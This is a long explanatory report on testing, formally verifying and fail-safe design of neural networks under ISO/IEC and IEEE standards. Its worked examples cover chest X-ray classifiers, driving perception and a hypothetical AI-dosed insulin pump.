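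Two further measures are suitable only for comparing networks. Separability methods estimate the smallest change to an input that could alter the decision. If the network's top answer leads the runner-up by m, and each unit of change in the input can reduce that lead by at most L, then no change smaller than m/L can alter the decision. With a lead of 0.6 and an L of 3, the limit is 0.2. Samples may miss the point where the lead falls fastest, so the method cited in the draft uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate L from them.

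Curvature analysis examines the geometric shape that a network's outputs form across a dataset. The argument is that a simpler, flatter shape means input changes have less effect. ISO/IEC advise against using either measure alone as an absolute assessment. A hospital can reasonably prefer the flatter of two otherwise equal networks, but nobody knows how flat a network needs to be for reading X-rays.

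The draft treats adversarial testing separately. The tester searches for adversarial examples by changing each input by no more than a fixed amount, and reports the share of inputs misclassified. ISO/IEC count this as in-domain robustness. The result depends on how hard the tester searched, so a low error rate may mean that the network is robust or that the search was weak.

### Three types of test dataset

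The draft describes three types of test data. A common dataset is a single collection that resembles the data expected in use, and the tester usually applies automated changes to it. Instance-level contrastive data consist of pairs that differ only in the condition under test, such as films of the same patient from the old and new machines. Set-level contrastive data consist of two separate collections, like the two sets of 1,000 images in the worked example. The collections can differ in size and source, but the main difference between them must be the condition under test.

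Testing the same images before and after a change gives more precise results than testing two separate sets. Suppose the counts in the worked example, 940 and 905, came from the same 1,000 images, and a digital change made 40 correct answers wrong and 5 wrong answers right. The drop is still 3.5 points, but the 95% interval now runs from about 2.2 to 4.8, entirely below the threshold. The interval is narrower because the differences between patients, which widened the first one, largely cancel out.

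Real pairs are hard to obtain in medicine, since an extra X-ray exposes the patient to radiation for no medical benefit. Developers can instead search an archive for near matches, create the second image digitally, or fall back on two separate sets of images, which may differ in more than the scanner. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a report on a chest X-ray competition, compared results on images from two institutions. The two sets also differed in how common each disease was, the mix of cases, the angle of view, the resolution and the range of brightness, so the report treats the comparison as exploratory. In the worked example, a harder mix of patients could explain the whole 3.5-point drop, and an easier mix could hide a much larger effect of the scanner.

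ISO/IEC require developers to document and justify how they chose, generated or altered the data, including any software they used. Readers could at least check this documentation for such differences.

### Does a pass predict performance in use?

Digital noise, blur and artificial fog are easy to add to an image, so developers rely on them heavily. A network that performs well on these altered images may still fail under natural changes.

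Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, examined this with 204 image classifiers and 213 test conditions. The classifiers sorted photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection. The researchers first had to separate robustness from general quality, because a more accurate network tends to do better on every test. They fitted a trend, β, that predicts a network's accuracy on the changed images from its accuracy on the standard ones. A network's effective robustness is how far it beats that prediction:

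ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard images and acc₂ is accuracy on the changed ones. If the trend predicts 80% for a network and the network scores 82%, its effective robustness is 2 percentage points.

The main comparison used a mild natural change, ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers had gathered to reproduce the original test. Robustness to digital corruptions barely predicted effective robustness on this set, with a correlation of 0.24. For adversarial changes, the correlation was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and blur, were better predictors than the average of all corruptions, but none predicted well across every natural change. Training on far more data helped most, but even in the best case it cut the drop on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

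These networks are now old. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that the traditional tests have become less challenging for networks trained on huge collections of web images, so the 2020 figures may not hold for current networks. But the lack of transfer persists. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) used images with deliberately difficult edits to test networks trained to resist adversarial changes or distribution shift, and neither kind of training solved the problem.

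A driving study, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), reached a more favourable conclusion. It compared about two dozen networks that label each pixel of a street scene as road, pedestrian and so on. All had been trained on Cityscapes, a set of images taken in ordinary weather in 50 cities in and around Germany. The researchers applied 15 digital corruptions to Cityscapes images, ran the networks on these and on ACDC, a set of real images of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow, and correlated the two sets of scores.

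| Digital corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that digital corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, but note that some individual corruptions are not. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The weak result for night is less surprising, since the usual brightness corruption makes an image lighter. All these correlations are rather uncertain because so few networks were tested.

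The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, and a better network tends to score well under both digital corruptions and real conditions. When Taori and colleagues removed that effect, most of the correlation disappeared. Digital corruptions can therefore help a carmaker choose between networks, but they are a poor guide to how much the chosen network's performance will drop on a foggy night, which is the drop a threshold is meant to limit.

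Detectors can also be tested in real bad weather, but few images are available. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one set of real fog images, Foggy Driving, which contains 101. If a detector handled 91 of them correctly, the 95% interval would extend about 6 points either way, too wide to check a 5-point threshold. Most of the research the paper surveys reports average precision, which summarises performance over many score thresholds, instead of results at the one threshold a car would use.

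More realistic artificial images may help. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compared ordinary digital perturbations with counterfactual images, which show roughly how a film would look if it came from a different scanner. For Philips scanners, the ordinary perturbations consistently underestimated the real loss of performance, while the counterfactual images came close to it. Across all runs, the predicted and real changes had a correlation of 0.95. This is much better evidence for a synthetic test than the driving study offers, but it applies only to known scanners, because an image generator cannot imitate a scanner without data from it.

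Even a test on real images from another hospital can mislead if it uses the wrong metric. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested two networks trained on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) on two outside collections, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. On CheXpert, the average area under the ROC curve fell from 0.857 to 0.824 for one network and from 0.844 to 0.803 for the other. On VinDr-CXR, it rose for both. A developer who allowed a drop of 0.05 in this metric would have passed both networks on both collections.

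At the score thresholds set on NIH films, however, the first network's sensitivity for oedema, or fluid in the lungs, fell from 42.4% to 0.8% on CheXpert, and its sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 40.9% to 13.6%. The second network detected no oedema. The first network still generally ranked films with either finding above those without it, with areas above 0.82. Its scores had shifted relative to the threshold, as in the earlier example of the hospital's new machines, so a locally chosen threshold might recover many of the missed cases.

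In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), networks tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on usually kept a high sensitivity but raised more false alarms. No network design was consistently robust, and the loss depended more on the pair of datasets than on the design. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, likewise found sensitivity above 85% in most tests at outside sites, but losses of up to 24% in specificity. A pass at one outside hospital is therefore weak evidence that a system will pass at another, where both the number and the kind of errors may change.

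Medical AI often performs worse at new sites. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* cites a review of radiology AI in which 81% of published tests on outside data showed a decline, and about a quarter showed a drop of at least 0.10 in the area under the curve. Many developers never run such a test. Of the studies covered in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 18.8% used outside data, and none tested robustness to noise or a change of domain.

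Because outside data are so rare, there is still a case for testing on digitally corrupted data. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that such tests cannot replace tests at several real sites but are better than testing at a single site alone. That seems right for finding weaknesses, since a network that fails under mild blur has a problem at any site, but a pass shows only that the network can handle blur.

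### Who should set the threshold?

The draft gives no numerical thresholds. Developers choose their own, based on the task, the domain, the particular use, existing knowledge and good practice.

There are good reasons not to set a universal limit on how far performance may drop. The standard has to cover speech recognisers and industrial sensors as well as X-ray networks, and a 5-point drop that is harmless in a program that sorts holiday photographs may be unacceptable in one that looks for collapsed lungs. A universal limit would also mean little without universal test data, since a 5-point drop under faint noise is much more serious than the same drop in thick fog. Developers usually know more than a standards committee about the conditions their product will meet.

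But developers also benefit from a pass, and they control much more than the threshold. They choose how strong the perturbation is. The driving study's corruptions come in five levels, and Agnihotri and colleagues used the third because earlier work had found the first too weak and the fifth too strong. A company could test at the first level and report a small drop. It could also pick corruptions that its network handles well, since *CNS-Bench* (2025) shows that the ranking of networks changes from one corruption to another. The oedema result shows that the choice of metric alone can turn a failure into a pass.

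ISO/IEC require developers to set the threshold before the assessment, but a developer who sets none at inception may do so during development, taking account of a baseline evaluation of the network's performance. A developer who has seen a 4-point drop in an early trial could then set the threshold at 5. The documentation has to justify the figure, but the draft does not require anyone outside the company to read the justification.

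Badea and colleagues had the opposite problem. They decided before their experiment that both of their X-ray networks must reach an average area under the curve of at least 0.75. Neither did, and their protocol had no plan for that outcome. They kept both networks, disclosed the decision and limited their claims to what their monitoring signals measure. That was reasonable for a research paper, but a manufacturer with a product ready to sell would have a strong incentive to lower the threshold instead.

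A threshold on the drop alone can also pass a less accurate network and fail a more accurate one. Taori and colleagues give the example of one network that falls from 80% to 75% accuracy and another that falls from 90% to 76%. With a threshold of 6 points, the first passes and the second fails, although the second is more accurate in both conditions. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a study of software that predicts how road users will move, notes that weak predictors can likewise show a small drop because they have little performance to lose. It therefore uses two scores. One compares each predictor with a naive baseline that uses no information about the map or other road users, and the other with a version of the same predictor trained without the shift.

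The need for flexibility justifies different thresholds for different uses, but that doesn't mean the seller should choose them. A hospital buying the X-ray network could write its own thresholds into the contract. It could require a minimum sensitivity at the score threshold it will use, and set a maximum drop that the upper end of the confidence interval must not exceed, with both measured on films from its own machines.

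## When can robustness be proved instead of sampled?

A formal proof covers every input in a defined domain, but to attempt one, engineers must describe the network, the domain and the requirement in exact mathematical terms. ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 sets out how to do this.

ISO/IEC divide the work into three steps. Engineers first describe the system as a mathematical model. This is easier for a neural network than for most software, because a trained network is already a long formula with fixed weights. They then state the requirement mathematically. Finally, they apply a formal method, which gives a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A counterexample is a specific input that breaks the requirement, so anyone can check it by running the network. If the result is inconclusive, the network may or may not meet the requirement.

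### Four properties

The draft of Part 3 takes its four kinds of requirement from Part 2, where each one covers a whole domain rather than a sample from it.

The usual stability requirement is local, which means that it concerns small changes to one input x:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, F(x′) = F(x)

Here F(x) is the network's answer and ε is the largest change allowed. The double bars measure the size of the change, often as the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the 2% change in the earlier X-ray example is ε = 0.02. Mangal, Leino and colleagues call the property in this formula local robustness in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023). Engineers can also ask how large ε can get before the formula fails.

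A local proof for one film does not apply to other films, so developers often try to prove stability for each image in a test set and report the certified accuracy, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and with proven stability. The proofs remove the need to sample perturbations of those images, but the test set is still only a sample of patients.

Global properties hold for all possible inputs. According to ISO/IEC, they are harder to specify when the individual inputs have no meaning by themselves. Engineers can state which values are valid for inputs such as distance and speed in an aircraft collision avoidance network, but they cannot do the same for the pixels of a chest X-ray.

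Sensitivity requirements suit networks that estimate a quantity. For the network that measures the air gap beside a collapsed lung, the requirement might be that no change within ε moves the estimate by more than 2 mm. (A note in the published standard has the idea backwards, since it describes a more sensitive network as less likely to respond to informative changes. ISO/IEC's 2022 draft had it the right way round.)

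Checking relevance means ranking the inputs by their influence on the output and comparing the ranking with what the developer expects. For example, the developer might expect the pixels showing the wheels to have the most influence when a network recognises a vehicle. Two networks can have very different rankings that are both acceptable, so ISO/IEC suggest agreeing in advance on how to settle disputes between experts, for instance by a vote.

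A reachability requirement specifies failure states to avoid or goal states to reach. For example, a carmaker might want to prove that a car whose brakes are controlled by a neural network, starting 50 metres behind another car, never hits it. The proof also requires a model of the environment, including the brakes and the road. If the model assumes a dry road, the proof does not apply on ice. If the model includes random events, the result is a probability.

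### A worked example of interval analysis

Abstract interpretation is a theory of how to approximate a program's behaviour safely. Cousot explains in *Abstract Interpretation Based Formal Methods and Future Challenges* that some approximation is needed because no general procedure can decide whether a program is correct. For a neural network, the method replaces the exact set of values a quantity can take with a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain them all. The simplest such set is an interval with a lower and an upper limit.

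Take a tiny network with two inputs, both near 0.5:

y = 0.5 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The requirement is that y stays above 0.

| Quantity | Each input varies by 0.1 | Each input varies by 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
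| Each ReLU term | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 |
| y according to the intervals | at least 0.1 | at least −0.1 |
| True minimum of y | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Result | proof | inconclusive |

In the second case the requirement is true, but interval analysis cannot prove it. It computes a separate range for each ReLU term and ignores the relation between them, so it allows both to equal 0.3 at once. The two terms can never both be positive, because x₂ − x₁ is the negative of x₁ − x₂.

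One remedy is to split the problem into two easy cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second term is zero and y is at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The same bound holds when x₂ is larger, so the two cases together prove the requirement.

Another remedy is to keep track of the connection. For z = x₁ − x₂ between −0.3 and 0.3, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 0.3)/2, and ReLU(−z) is at most (−z + 0.3)/2. Adding these linear bounds cancels z and leaves 0.3, so y is again at least 0.2. In larger networks the bounds are rarely this tight, so verifiers combine them with splitting.

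If each input may vary by 0.3, the requirement does not hold, because the inputs x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.2 give y = −0.1.

### Sound and complete methods

A method is sound if everything it proves is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Interval analysis is sound but incomplete, as the second column of the table shows.

Solvers can be both. A solver receives the network and the opposite of the requirement as a set of constraints, here "y is 0 or less", and searches for an input that satisfies them all. Any such input is a counterexample, and if none exists, the requirement is proved. The search is difficult because each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers can rule out most of these in bulk, but Mangal and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete,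 so no known method solves every case quickly. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes how researchers therefore turned to bounding methods that need less computation.

Reachability analysis follows a set of states through time. For the braking network, it would compute every gap and speed possible after a tenth of a second, then use that set to compute the next one, and check each set for collisions. Approximation errors accumulate, so after many steps the computed set may include collisions that could never happen.

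Model checking explores the states of a finite model. It can apply to recurrent networks, which carry information from one input to the next. ISO/IEC describe training a simpler finite-state machine to imitate the network, then checking that machine. The result applies to the network only as far as the two behave alike.

### What verifiers can handle

Developers of verification tools compete every year on a shared set of problems. Each problem has a network, a requirement and a time limit. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams and 25 benchmarks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150.

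The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 settled and no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

These are some of α,β-CROWN's results:

| Network | Size | Problems and time limit | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
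|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 weights, 5 inputs | 186, at 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photo classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million weights, 150,528 inputs | 18, averaging 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 weights, 3,072 inputs | 200, at 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Simplified object detector (YOLO) | 8,112 inputs | 72, averaging 5 minutes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
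| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million weights | 45, at 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 weights, 30 inputs | 1,080, at 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard the network is to verify. The tool found a proof for every problem on the largest network in the table, although some of those problems allowed changes to only one pixel. It failed on more than a third of the problems for the much smaller vision transformers, partly because they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

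The traffic sign networks are the closest of these to a real driving task. They read between 82% and 96% of German signs correctly in ordinary tests, but when the competition tested them with nine images and five sizes of change, no tool could prove robustness in any case. The object detector did much better, but its developers had trained it to resist small changes and replaced most of the original YOLO network with a far smaller one. The requirement was also mild, because only one predicted box had to keep identifying the object, while a driverless car needs to find every pedestrian and place each one accurately.

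The benchmarks closest to medicine were sentence filters, one of which deals with harmful advice from medical chatbots. None of the benchmarks involved medical images. For the sentence filters, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small filter that takes those numbers as input. The tester draws a box around the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence and checks whether the filter gives the same result for every point in the box. Some points may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may not be something a patient could type.

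Training a network to make proofs easier can reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, or 0.8% of the brightness range, one network classified 83.5% of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, classified 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

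### Errors in the proofs themselves

A sound method can still give wrong answers if its software has bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. That result deserves some suspicion because ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and the benchmark's designers had filtered out images with counterexamples that a standard attack could find, which makes false proofs hard to catch. Ladner and colleagues list requiring tools to supply proofs of their own results as a longer-term goal.

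Many proofs assume that a network computes with exact numbers, but computers round, and different machines may round differently. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the order or precision of a machine's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. The researchers found that these networks fooled every verifier they tested.

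A hospital is unlikely to encounter a network built for this purpose unless its supplier is malicious, but ordinary rounding matters too. On the competition's 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and refuted 16. Two other tools refuted 17, so at least one problem received both a proof and a counterexample. Both answers earned full points. The rules allow this when a counterexample breaks the requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Requiring y to stay above 0.001 instead of 0 would leave room for small rounding errors.

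A proof also applies only to one set of weights, so a manufacturer that retrains its X-ray network needs to run the proofs again. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness varies widely between networks that differ only in the random numbers used to start training.

### What a proof about pixels leaves out

A new scanner may change X-ray images by more than the 2% that a proof covers. An unfamiliar obstacle, such as an overturned lorry, differs so much from every image in the car's test set that no practical value of ε would cover it.

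A certificate shows only that nearby images get the same answer, and that answer can be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that even an image an attacker has already altered can have a certificate. They worry that words such as "guarantee" will persuade users to drop other protections, even though the usual certificates are unlikely to cover a simple rotation of the image.

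One option is to prove a property other than pixel-by-pixel stability. *FocusBranch* (2026) limits the number of changed pixels, which might suit a detector with a few dead pixels. ISO/IEC give rotation by up to 5 degrees as an example requirement. Engineers could describe a contrast change as x′ = ax + b, with a between 0.8 and 1.2 and b between −0.1 and 0.1. This covers changes much larger than 2%, but only a and b are unknown.

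The competition includes some proofs of this kind. In one benchmark, a second network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and several tools settled all 72 problems, proving robustness in 64. In another, which covers indoor camera movement, the best tools proved 93 of 100 cases, but the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. Such proofs require someone to describe the change first. A manufacturer can describe a change in contrast, but not the effects of a scanner whose images it has never seen, or every object that might fall onto a road.

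Mangal and colleagues defend proofs of robustness to small pixel changes as a minimum requirement. They argue that a network is unsafe if an invisible change can flip its diagnosis, whatever else it does well. Nobody has defined mathematically when two images mean the same thing, so small changes are a practical place to start. They add that defences tested only against known attacks tend to fail against new ones, while a proof covers every attack within its limits. But they acknowledge that few companies use certified defences and that the practical effect of the research is unclear.

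The minimum-requirement argument is convincing for counterexamples, which are a good reason to reject or repair a network. A proof is much weaker evidence that a network will work with new scanners or in bad weather, given that Taori and colleagues found almost no link between resistance to adversarial changes and effective robustness on new photographs.

Both sides see some use in a missing certificate. Mangal and colleagues describe systems that attempt a proof for each input during use and give no answer if the proof fails. Cullen and colleagues consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable, actionable information that certification now provides. The X-ray network could likewise pass every uncertified film to a radiologist, but there could be many referrals. With the first CIFAR-10 network above, up to 34 of every 100 images would have no certificate, even with a time limit of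 1,000 seconds per image.

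## What does IEEE 7009 ask of a fail-safe design?

IEEE 7009-2024 covers the design of fail-safe mechanisms for machines that act on their own. Such a machine often has less time and no human to defer to, whereas an X-ray network that cannot certify a film can pass it to a radiologist and wait. IEEE (2024) describes the 45-page standard as a baseline of methods and tools for developers, as well as for users and regulators.

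IEEE's public summary gives the standard's subject but none of its individual requirements. The index terms in IEEE's online library include anomalous behaviour, hazardous situations, a tolerance factor, unacceptable and residual risk, and the responsible stakeholder. They are listed without definitions, but most have settled meanings in safety engineering. The working group's published reading list, *7009X EB*, includes two of the field's main reference works. These are ISO/IEC Guide 51, on how to deal with safety in standards, and all seven parts of IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic control systems.

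A hypothetical insulin pump shows what the terms usually mean. The wearer has type 1 diabetes and makes almost no insulin. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, a neural network calculates a dose, and the pump delivers it.

| Term | Usual meaning | In the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous behaviour | behaviour outside what the designers expect | the network proposes a large dose at 3 a.m. |
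| Hazardous situation | people, property or the environment are exposed to a source of harm | the wearer is asleep and connected to the pump |
| Tolerance | how far behaviour may deviate before the system responds | glucose readings may move by a set amount in five minutes |
| Unacceptable risk | a combination of likelihood and severity that society would not accept | a fatal overdose every few thousand nights |
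| Residual risk | what remains after protective measures | a sensor that drifts too slowly for any check to notice |
| Responsible stakeholder | whoever has to act or answer for the outcome | the manufacturer, the clinician who sets the pump up, and the wearer |

IEEE 7009 may define these terms differently. The meaning of "tolerance factor" is the least certain, since it could refer to tolerable risk instead of tolerable deviation.

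Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2022) described an unfinished draft of the standard in *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard*. They traced failures to worn components, natural stresses from a system's surroundings and the system's inadequate model of those surroundings. They also worked through two use cases, one from a heavily regulated sector and one from a lightly regulated one. A pump maker already has to satisfy a medical regulator, while the maker of a shop robot may have few requirements to follow besides the standard.

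### How the standard was written, and the missing scale

The project authorisation of 2017 expected about 30 active participants. The ballot on the draft, which began in November 2023, closed in March 2024.

The working group compiled an evidence base to help its members review drafts. The first formal version, dated December 2022, more than five years into the project, had 263 sources. The first public release has 505, of which 72% are systematic reviews and similar syntheses, 14% empirical studies and 9% reference standards. Some of the 505 were collected for a planned extension, so the total overstates how many sources the group assembled for the 2024 standard. Wallace, who compiled the list, warns readers against "confusing correlation with causation", since a listed source did not necessarily influence the text.

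The list is still worth reading for its several accident reports. One concerns the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. A number too large for its storage format caused an error in the rocket's navigation units, which shut down, as designed for any such error. The rocket then veered off course and broke up. Shutting down is a sensible response for many devices on the ground, but the rocket could not fly without these units.

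Two catalogues still mention a scale for grading how safely a system fails, although IEEE's published summary omits it. AI Standards Hub (2024) shows the old scope beside the publication date, and a European catalogue reproduces the old IEEE wording. A reader of either would reasonably expect the standard to contain a scale.

The AI Standards Hub entry has a 2022 copyright notice, which suggests that the scale was still in the official scope that year and was removed before publication. IEEE's public pages do not explain why, and the summary is short, so the full text may still include some form of grading. One plausible reason for removing the scale is that it would have to compare different kinds of failure. For example, it is unclear whether a drone that lands safely after 99 of 100 faults fails more or less safely than a pump that raises an alarm after 999 of 1,000. Requirements avoid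 this problem because a design either meets them or does not, but a hospital would have no grade to help it choose between two pumps that both meet them.

### The fail-safe sequence in an insulin pump

A fail-safe response can be divided into five steps: detect the problem, decide what to do, intervene, reach a safe state and recover. This general scheme may not match the clauses of IEEE 7009.

Suppose the sensor reads 6 millimoles of glucose per litre (mmol/L) one night, and 14 five minutes later. Many people with diabetes aim for roughly 4 to 10. One unit of insulin lowers this wearer's glucose by about 2 mmol/L, so the network proposes

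(14 − 6) / 2 = 4 units

If the true value is still 6, four units are enough to remove 8 mmol/L, more than the wearer has. The wearer could have a seizure, lose consciousness and die.

A simple check can detect this fault without AI. Glucose rarely moves by more than about 1.5 mmol/L in five minutes, so a jump of 8 would stand out. Subtler faults are harder to catch, and a tighter tolerance that catches more of them also raises more false alarms. The sensor takes 288 readings a day. If the check wrongly flags 1% of them, the pump raises about three false alarms a day, and a tired wearer may start to ignore them. If errors were independent, waiting for two odd readings in a row would cut this to 288 × 0.01² a day, or about one every five weeks. But errors often occur together, since a wearer who lies on the sensor can distort its readings for many minutes. Waiting also delays the response to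 a real fault.

The pump cannot determine for certain whether the reading is correct, but it can compare the harm from the two possible mistakes. Withholding the extra dose when the wearer's glucose really is 14 leaves it high for perhaps another half hour, which does little harm. Delivering the dose on a false reading may kill the wearer. The pump should therefore withhold the dose and prompt the wearer for a finger-prick test.

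The intervention has a deadline:

detection time + decision time + intervention time < time until harm is unavoidable

The pump has to run the check before each dose, because nobody can take insulin back out of the body. Insulin takes hours to have its full effect, but after delivery only the wearer or someone nearby can help, by treating the low glucose.

Choosing the safe state is the hardest step. Switching the pump off prevents an overdose, but pumps normally use only fast-acting insulin, which wears off within a few hours. Without insulin, acids called ketones build up in the blood, which can also be fatal. A better fallback is a low preset rate, say 0.8 units an hour, chosen by a clinician for this wearer. But if glucose is really falling towards a dangerous level, the pump should pause delivery. It therefore needs two safe states and enough trustworthy information to choose between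 them. If its tube is blocked, it can reach neither state, and the wearer has to inject insulin by hand.

The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) calls a system passively safe if it remains safe when it does nothing. The pump is passively safe for an hour or two at most. A drone in one of the report's case studies, which inspects underground mines without satellite positioning, is not passively safe in flight. After a failure such as a lost signal, it has to retrace its path and land. The hazards include collision, fire and explosion. The drone can reach its safe state only if much of its navigation still works, so engineers have to test the fallback as thoroughly as normal flight. The report lists the need for stronger evidence for operation in harsh underground conditions as an open problem.

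Recovery can cause a second failure. If the pump returns to automatic dosing after one normal reading, a loose sensor could make it switch back and forth all night. The conditions for resuming automatic dosing should be stricter than those for stopping it, for example three consistent readings and a matching finger-prick test. The network also needs a record of the insulin the pump delivered while automatic dosing was off. Otherwise it may not account for that insulin and calculate too large a dose.

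A designer could avoid most of these problems by making the pump fall back to the preset rate at the slightest doubt, but the wearer would then spend much of the day without automatic dosing. Farrell and colleagues warn more generally that autonomous systems may end up safe only because they are no longer meaningfully autonomous.

### Where to put a non-AI supervisor

In the pump's jump check, a conventional program supervises a neural network. ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers such arrangements. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system responding correctly. The Australian edition, Standards Australia's *SA TR ISO/IEC 5469:2024* (2024), describes three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a separate non-AI function keeps safe, and as a tool for designing safety functions.

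Engineers who follow the report classify an AI component by usage level and technology class. The usage level describes the component's role in relation to the safety function. The technology class describes whether engineers can use existing techniques to develop and review the component fully (Class I), only partly (Class II) or not at all (Class III).

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies this classification to a system that shows operators where leaking hydrogen may spread. A monitoring component informs a supervisor, which can override the AI. A separate emergency shutdown runs on conventional safety logic. The AI therefore has usage level D, meaning it is not part of the safety function and existing measures for reducing risk are enough. The paper adds that level D allows the models to update while in use. If the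 AI could prevent or delay the shutdown, engineers would need evidence about the network itself, which is much harder to get.

Nemko, a certification company, summarises three architectures from TR 5469:

| Architecture | How it works | In the pump | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-AI backup | takes over when the AI fails | the preset rate | something has to notice the failure first |
| Supervisory limits | restrict what the AI can do | a cap on each extra dose | a strict cap also limits correct doses |
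| Redundant voting | several AI models run together, and the system rejects an outlying answer | three networks each calculate a dose | all three can make the same mistake |

The cap works even if nobody notices that the network is wrong, but it also limits the dose when the reading is correct. Suppose the designers want to keep a wearer at 6 mmol/L from falling below 4 after a false reading. The largest extra dose they can allow is (6 − 4) / 2 = 1 unit. If the wearer's glucose really is 14, one unit lowers it only to 12. The designers could loosen the cap when other evidence supports the reading, such as a recent finger-prick test, but the supervisor would then be more complicated and have more ways to fail.

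Voting looks very effective if the models make independent errors. With three networks that are each wrong 1% of the time, the chance that at least two are wrong together is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03%. Networks trained on similar data tend to fail on the same inputs, however. If all three are wrong together in just 0.2% of cases, the majority is wrong almost seven times as often as the calculation predicts. Ariane 5 had two navigation units with identical software, and both failed in the same way within a fraction of a second. In the pump, a false glucose reading could mislead all three networks at once, so voting would not prevent the overdose.

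A supervisor can also share a fault with the AI. Brown University teaching slides describe a "doer/checker" design, in which one component does the work and another checks it. The checker needs a higher safety integrity level, a grade for how dependable a safety function has to be. When it finds a problem, it can switch to another component, call a human operator or shut the system off. But the two may still share memory, a processor, power or sensors. If the pump's supervisor and network both read the same sensor, a slow drift in its readings will cause errors in both. A second sensor would help, but the patient would have to wear another device.

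Some sectors require more separation. In the nuclear inspection robot that Farrell and colleagues describe, the safety system runs in parallel with the control system and must be physically separate from it and independent of it. This separation is sensible for a robot near radioactive material, but it is difficult to achieve in a device worn under clothing.

TR 5469 is informative, so a manufacturer can choose any of these arrangements or none. Its successor, TS 22440, is a three-part technical specification and will have more authority. According to ISO/IEC, Part 1 keeps the three uses of AI but sets requirements, including on architectures, for use with existing functional safety standards. Part 2 provides guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 3 gives examples, and comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence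 — Functional safety and AI systems*, a Serbian catalogue entry. In October 2026 the hydrogen paper still described TS 22440 as a committee draft, so its rules on supervisors may change.

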